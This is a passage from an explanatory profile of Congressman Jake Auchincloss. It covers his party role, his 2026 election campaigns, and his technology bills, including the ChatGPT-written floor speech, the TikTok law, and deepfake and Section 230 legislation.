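Drugmakers also like to blame benefit managers for high prices, so a skeptic could argue that this cause is unlikely to hurt Auchincloss with the biotech companies around Boston. BioCentury noted that employees of RA Capital and two other investment firms were among the top five sources of money for his political action committee in 2023–24. But he had proposed regulating benefit managers as early as 2021, and forcing some of the country's largest health companies to sell their pharmacies is a bold idea.

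### Place in the Democratic Party

After the nine-way primary of 2020, Auchincloss had no opponent on the primary or general election ballot in 2022 or 2024. He won 96.9 percent of the general election vote in 2022 and 97.2 percent in 2024, with write-ins making up the rest. Those percentages show how secure he was, but they are weak evidence of his popularity because voters had no listed alternative.

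That security made a Senate race possible, and people speculated for months that he would challenge Ed Markey in the 2026 Democratic primary. In mid-September 2025 he told the Boston Globe, "I am not going to challenge Ed," according to WSAR's *Auchincloss won't challenge Markey in next year's US Senate primary*, but he declined to endorse Markey. He said he had spent six months considering how he could best help and had decided that "an expensive primary campaign" would achieve less than chairing a new group, Majority Democrats. His predecessor's loss to Markey in 2020 was another reason for caution.

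Majority Democrats started in July 2025 with more than 30 elected officials from local, state and national government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described its members as younger politicians who had won tough races or done better than the party as a whole. Auchincloss won a tough primary in 2020, but he ran behind Joe Biden in his district that November. The group helps members with campaign messages and policy, and recruits and supports candidates. It registered as a hybrid PAC, which can give limited sums to candidates from one account and raise unlimited money for independent spending through another. As with the super PAC in 2020, Auchincloss is working within a campaign finance system he says he wants to change.

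In an essay on the Majority Democrats website, Auchincloss wrote that the party should take the best ideas from several factions. He credited progressives with seeing that equal opportunity requires a level playing field as well as equal rules, libertarians with a distrust of concentrated power, and populists with a willingness to fight corruption.

The group is often more combative toward Republicans than its moderate image suggests. In September 2025 it demanded that Republicans repeal major parts of President Trump's tax and spending law or face a government shutdown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) called this the kind of hard line that some grassroots Democrats had wanted for months. Auchincloss was still chair in March 2026, when the group added nine state and local officials.

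Auchincloss has also voted with his party more often than his reputation suggests. FiveThirtyEight, a site that tracked congressional votes, found that he had voted with Biden's position 100 percent of the time. He has occasionally broken with most Democrats. In 2023, in what he called a "tough vote", he was one of nine House Democrats to support a Republican amendment on teaching about race in military schools.

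### After the Democratic takeover

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over the House committees in January 2027. Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats were already preparing to run Energy and Commerce. Auchincloss's own assignments had apparently not been announced by early December.

He will most likely stay on the committee, since members rarely give up a seat there, but his subcommittees could well change. The majority party takes more seats on each subcommittee, and in the outgoing Congress Republicans held 17 of the 31 on Communications and Technology. If that ratio were reversed, Democrats would have three more seats to fill, plus any left open by departing members. A seat on that subcommittee would let Auchincloss work on Section 230 bills from the first markup, though he might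 have to give up one of his current subcommittees to get it. He is unlikely to chair a subcommittee soon because he has been on the committee for only two years.

In *With a New Democratic House, the Massachusetts West Rises Again…* (2026), Western Mass Politics & Insight expects Massachusetts Democrats to also hold several of the posts that decide what happens to a bill, with Katherine Clark as majority leader, Richard Neal as chair of Ways and Means and James McGovern as chair of the Rules Committee. Clark would help schedule votes, and McGovern's committee sets the terms of debate for most major bills. Neal's committee shares responsibility for the pharmacy bill.

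Auchincloss will have to formally reintroduce his pharmacy bills and the Deepfake Liability Act, because bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

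## How technology policy became a focus

Before he entered Congress, Auchincloss worked at a cybersecurity startup and in Liberty Mutual's innovation lab. He spoke about that career in February 2022 at State of the Net, an internet policy conference in Washington, when he was still better known for the fight over drug prices. A year later, he gave a speech he had not written, which drew national attention to him on technology.

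### The ChatGPT speech

On January 25, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Auchincloss read a one-minute speech generated by the chatbot on the House floor. The speech promoted a bill he planned to reintroduce, the United States-Israel Artificial Intelligence Center Act, which would create a joint research center in the United States.

Auchincloss asked ChatGPT for a 100-word speech and refined his prompt several times, according to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story his office reposted. The version in the Congressional Record, *Cementing the United States-Israel AI Partnership* (2023), is about 125 words long and does not mention ChatGPT. Auchincloss guessed that none of the dozen or so colleagues on the floor knew ChatGPT had written the speech. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech read in Congress.

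The speech was forgettable. It called the bill "a critical step forward" but gave neither the center's cost nor an example of what it would study. The speech worked better as a demonstration, which was largely its purpose. Auchincloss told CNN that he wanted Congress to debate AI policy early and "not be 10 years behind the ball" as it had been on social media, NDTV reported.

In his office's *Rep. Jake Auchincloss uses ChatGPT artificial intelligence to write House speech* (2023), Auchincloss said systems like ChatGPT "are not intelligence in the way humans conceive of it". He described them as models that predict the next word using more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That figure was probably too high for ChatGPT, because it descended from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

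He also told the Associated Press that the country needed a "public counterweight" to the big technology companies, so that universities and smaller developers could get the same computing power, algorithms and data. The bills he is now known for instead address the harm that platforms do to their users.

### TikTok and the age of 16

In April 2023, federal agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old Air National Guard member, in Auchincloss's district on suspicion of leaking classified documents. A week later, Auchincloss published *As immaturity, hate brew online, Congress should move to protect children* (2023), an op-ed that called for raising the age of internet use to 16 and enforcing it. The case was an odd basis for the proposal, because Teixeira was five years past that age. The proposal would still be a big change, because federal privacy law gives children's data special protection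 only until they turn 13, which is why most platforms set their minimum age at 13. Auchincloss has since written a bill to raise the age of "internet adulthood" to 16.

In March 2024 Auchincloss co-sponsored a bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, sell the app or lose access to the US market. The leaders of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, on which he then sat, had introduced the bill, and it became law that April. Auchincloss, who has called TikTok "digital fentanyl", said the law was about more than national security. He also wanted to control "attention fracking", his term for how social media companies extract people's attention for profit. He thought it self-evident that TikTok disproportionately promoted anti-American and anti-Israel content to its American users.

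National security was the strongest of these arguments. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data, not on what TikTok showed them. A forced sale does little to protect people's attention, since an American owner has the same reason to keep them scrolling. If attention is the main problem, the remedy has to apply to every platform.

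### Two deepfake bills

On July 30, 2024, Auchincloss and Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Intimate Privacy Protection Act. It would have made Section 230 protection depend on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. According to the release from Auchincloss's office, *Auchincloss Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tackle Rise in Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024), platforms would have needed a process to remove abusive material within 24 hours if they knew or had reason to know about it. The release also presented the bill as a response to AI-generated misinformation and harm to "our democracy". The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

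Congress then passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House vote was 409–2, and President Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025, Deseret News reported.

Auchincloss built his second bill, the Deepfake Liability Act, on that law and introduced it on December 1, 2025, with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It is more modest than his first bill in two ways. Its rules on forgeries cover only sexually explicit ones, so they would not apply to a fake video of a politician giving a speech. It would also give platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a request.

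### What would happen to one faked image

A man could use a "nudification" app to turn an ordinary photograph of his former girlfriend into a realistic nude, then post it on a social network to humiliate her.

Under present law, he has committed a federal crime. She can report the image to the network, which has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up this system. If the network ignores her, the Federal Trade Commission can take action, but Section 230 would probably block her from suing the network. She could sue the man if she could prove who he was. The act does not require the network to look for such images before anyone complains, or to keep records that would help her in court.

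Under the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), the network's responsibilities would begin before he posted anything. It would need a process to prevent cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations "to the extent practicable". The text does not specify how, but a network might, for example, block copies of images it had already removed or refuse advertisements for nudification apps. The Federal Trade Commission would have 180 days to write the rules.

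If the image got through, she would send the network a signed request that identified it and explained why she believed it had been posted without her consent. She would also have to state, under penalty of perjury, that she was the person in it. The 48-hour deadline would not change. The bill would extend the procedure to cyberstalking, so she could also report a series of posts that targeted her and caused serious distress, even if they contained no images.

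The network would have to preserve the data she needed for legal proceedings and could not use that data for anything else. It would also need a process to remove or block content a court had found unlawful.

A network would keep its immunity if it had a reasonable process, even if that process missed her image. Otherwise, it would lose the main protection in Section 230. The text does not limit that loss to claims about deepfakes, so other people could also sue the network over defamatory posts, for example. She would still have to prove that the network had broken some other law or been negligent, but Section 230 would no longer stop her case at the start.

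The bill would not help with every image. Its removal procedure exempts email and messaging services, so it would do nothing about a fake that the man sent to a group chat. To be covered, a forgery must also be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real picture, which excludes crude fakes.

His office's *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025) makes the bill sound somewhat tougher than its actual text. It lists a process for investigating complaints and another for removing material that a platform "has reason to know" is abusive, but the bill contains neither. The wording for both also appears in the 2024 release, so it is probably left over from the earlier bill.

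### AI-generated content and Section 230

Section 230 protects a platform only for information that someone else provided. Under the law, anyone even partly responsible for the "creation or development" of information counts as its provider. The bill would add that creation or development includes "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model".

If the man had made the image with the social network's own AI tool, the network would have helped create it and could not claim immunity. Auchincloss's office describes the change more broadly, as clarifying that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. If he had used a separate app and uploaded the result, the network would only be hosting a user's post, and its immunity would depend on whether it met the duty of care.

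Chatbot companies would face more risk because their own models generate the answers. The new definition covers more than sexual images, so it would also apply if a chatbot's answer defamed someone. This is consistent with Auchincloss's stated reason, that AI should not have "special privileges & immunities that journalists don't get".

The words "solicitation" and "encouragement" target sites that invite abuse. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that encouraging defamatory posts did not by itself make the gossip site TheDirty responsible for them. Danielle Citron, a law professor and vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse, says the bill would correct an "overbroad judicial interpretation" of this kind.

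### The free speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the removal system in the earlier TAKE IT DOWN Act. It argued that the law's short deadlines and broad wording would push platforms to use automated filters and delete lawful material, including news reporting, protest images and LGBTQ content, according to Deseret News. Auchincloss's bill relies on that system, and the concern applies to it at least as strongly because a platform could lose its immunity for removing too little but is protected if it removes lawful material in good faith.

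Maloy answers that companies that take the problem seriously "will keep their protections under the law". Citron argues that "nearly every industry owes basic duties to prevent foreseeable harm", and that technology companies should too. She used the same words to support the 2024 bill, so her statement is a general case for a duty of care rather than a reply to the worry about excessive removal.

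The text gives a better answer than either of them. Its removal procedure excludes matters of public concern and images that people voluntarily exposed in public, and the perjury rule should deter impostors. Deleting a doubtful post would still be cheaper than investigating it, so some lawful speech would probably disappear.

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Auchincloss introduced it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

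### The "UnAnxious Generation" package

The Deepfake Liability Act was one of three bills that Auchincloss announced as the "UnAnxious Generation" package. The name refers to *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media have harmed children's mental health. Other researchers dispute how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage anxiety and depression.

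Auchincloss has cited Jonathan Haidt as an influence on his campaign against "digital dopamine", the rewards that keep children on their phones. In *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt recommends no social media before 16, an age Auchincloss had proposed almost a year before the book came out. Auchincloss also admires Haidt's work on moral psychology and argues that Democrats lost ground because voters did not see them as defenders of social order.

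*Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit* (Alter, 2025), published in TIME, quoted Auchincloss as saying that social media companies were "treating our youth like products, not people". He said the package of bills targeted the three things the companies valued most: their legal immunity, the time teenagers spend on their apps, and the money they make from advertising to children.

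Auchincloss had earlier proposed raising the age limit to 16, but the package does not do so. The Parents Over Platforms Act, which he introduced with Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, is mainly meant to enforce existing limits. Parents would enter a child's age when setting up a phone, and the app store would pass an age range to apps so that they could keep out children under 13. According to his office's *Reps. Auchincloss, Houchin introduce Bipartisan Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025), the bill would also ban targeted advertising based on children's data and require app stores to give parents one central set of controls.

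Auchincloss thinks age checks belong in the phone's operating system rather than in each app, according to the Center for New Liberalism's *Putting Parents over Platforms ft. Rep. Jake Auchincloss*. This is a sensible way to limit how many companies collect a child's personal details. But an age limit of 13 would not have kept out Houchin's own daughter, whose experience was Houchin's reason for the bill. She was already 13 when she secretly joined a platform and began messaging strangers, and the company told Houchin that the account was legal. Her protection would have depended on the parental controls.

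The third bill, the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, would impose a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion. A company with $20 billion in taxable revenue would owe $8.75 billion, regardless of its profit. According to his office's *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025), the money would pay for one-on-one tutoring, career and technical education, and tax credits to support local journalism.

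Auchincloss told Alter that the tax was aimed at major social media companies, "not the recipe blogs". It would probably also apply to search engines and online stores that sell a lot of advertising. His office justified it partly with a Harvard estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from users under 18 in 2022, but the tax would also cover advertising aimed at adults. The bill's original co-sponsor, Maggie Goodlander of New Hampshire, is a Democrat, and a tax this large had little chance in a Republican House.

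### The 2026 election

Jason Poulos, an AI researcher from Sherborn, challenged Auchincloss in the 2026 Democratic primary. He has a doctorate in political science from Berkeley and had worked under contract for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, according to Fig City News' *Jason Poulos challenges Auchincloss in MA-4 primary, warns AI is displacing workers* (2026).

Poulos saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs. He wanted a universal basic income, stronger unions, taxes on companies that replace workers with machines, and Medicare for All so that people who lost their jobs would keep their health insurance. In The Heights' *AI Researcher Jason Poulos Challenges Jake Auchincloss in MA-4*, he said AI had caused about 50,000 layoffs the previous year and that the country had to prepare for "persistent double-digit unemployment". His campaign website said AI was already displacing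 millions of workers, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

Auchincloss's bills barely touch this subject. The closest they come is the fund for career and technical education in his advertising tax. The two men therefore had different priorities on AI more than opposing positions. They disagreed more directly on surveillance, where Poulos attacked Auchincloss's 2024 vote to extend warrantless surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Auchincloss's office disputed in the Fig City News article Poulos's claims about Pentagon spending and campaign finance, but apparently not his claim about the surveillance vote.

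Money from technology companies became a bigger issue. Employees of Palantir, which makes data software used by immigration agents and the military, gave Auchincloss $25,350. The Heights reported that this was less than 1 percent of the nearly $3 million he had raised for the race. Poulos replied in *Palantir Built ICE's Surveillance Machine* that most of the six donors were senior leaders. The donors included the chief executive, Alex Karp, who gave $7,000. Opponents of the donations demonstrated outside Auchincloss's Newton office.

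In August a super PAC called Protect Progress began sending mail in support of Auchincloss. It belongs to Fairshake, a network funded largely by the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Poulos (2026), in *The Crypto Money in Our Primary Comes From Trump's Tech Allies*, counted $94,763.80 in spending by August 20. Two days later the group reported another $47,381.90 in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), for a total of $142,145.70. That was small compared with the nearly $7 million Auchincloss had, but more than 15 times what Poulos had raised by the end of March.

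Poulos pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz's founders were also major donors to Trump's super PAC and asked Auchincloss to renounce the spending. The network supports candidates of both parties who favor its regulatory agenda, so its help suggests the crypto industry liked Auchincloss's record, not that he was close to Trump. The group also certified that it had not coordinated with him. The timing was still awkward because Auchincloss (2026), in a March op-ed for The Hill, had accused Meta of preparing to spend millions through super PACs "to intimidate legislators".

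He does not seem to have replied publicly about either the Palantir donations or the crypto mailings.

Auchincloss won the September 1 primary with 66,952 votes (73.1 percent). Poulos received 24,524 (26.8 percent), a respectable showing for a challenger with so little money. On November 3, Auchincloss beat the Republican, Tom Stalcup, by 66.5 percent to 33.1 percent, a much wider margin than in 2020.

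Neither result is much evidence of what voters thought of his technology policy. DiMella (2026), in *House Democrat survives left-flank challenge as Bernie volunteer mounts insurgent bid*, described a primary about Medicare for All, military aid to Israel, and Auchincloss's ties to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Israel was also the issue on which he visibly changed his position. In July, seven weeks before the primary, he announced that he would vote to cut off aid to Israel, and later called this a "pro-Israel, anti-Netanyahu vote".

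### Frontier AI, state laws and data centers

Auchincloss does not appear to have taken a prominent position on the main AI disputes of 2026, such as the safety of the most capable models or whether federal law should override state AI laws.

In June, Auchincloss's fellow Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

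His clearest comment of the year on data centers was an attack on Meta's lobbying. In his March op-ed, he accused the company of building a data center in Louisiana to win favor with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who represents the state. He sits on the Energy subcommittee but did not set out a policy on data centers' power use or costs.

A federal override of state laws could weaken his own bill. Removing a platform's Section 230 protection helps the victim of a deepfake only if another law lets her sue, and that will often be a state law. If the override is broad enough to cover that law, she could have no claim.
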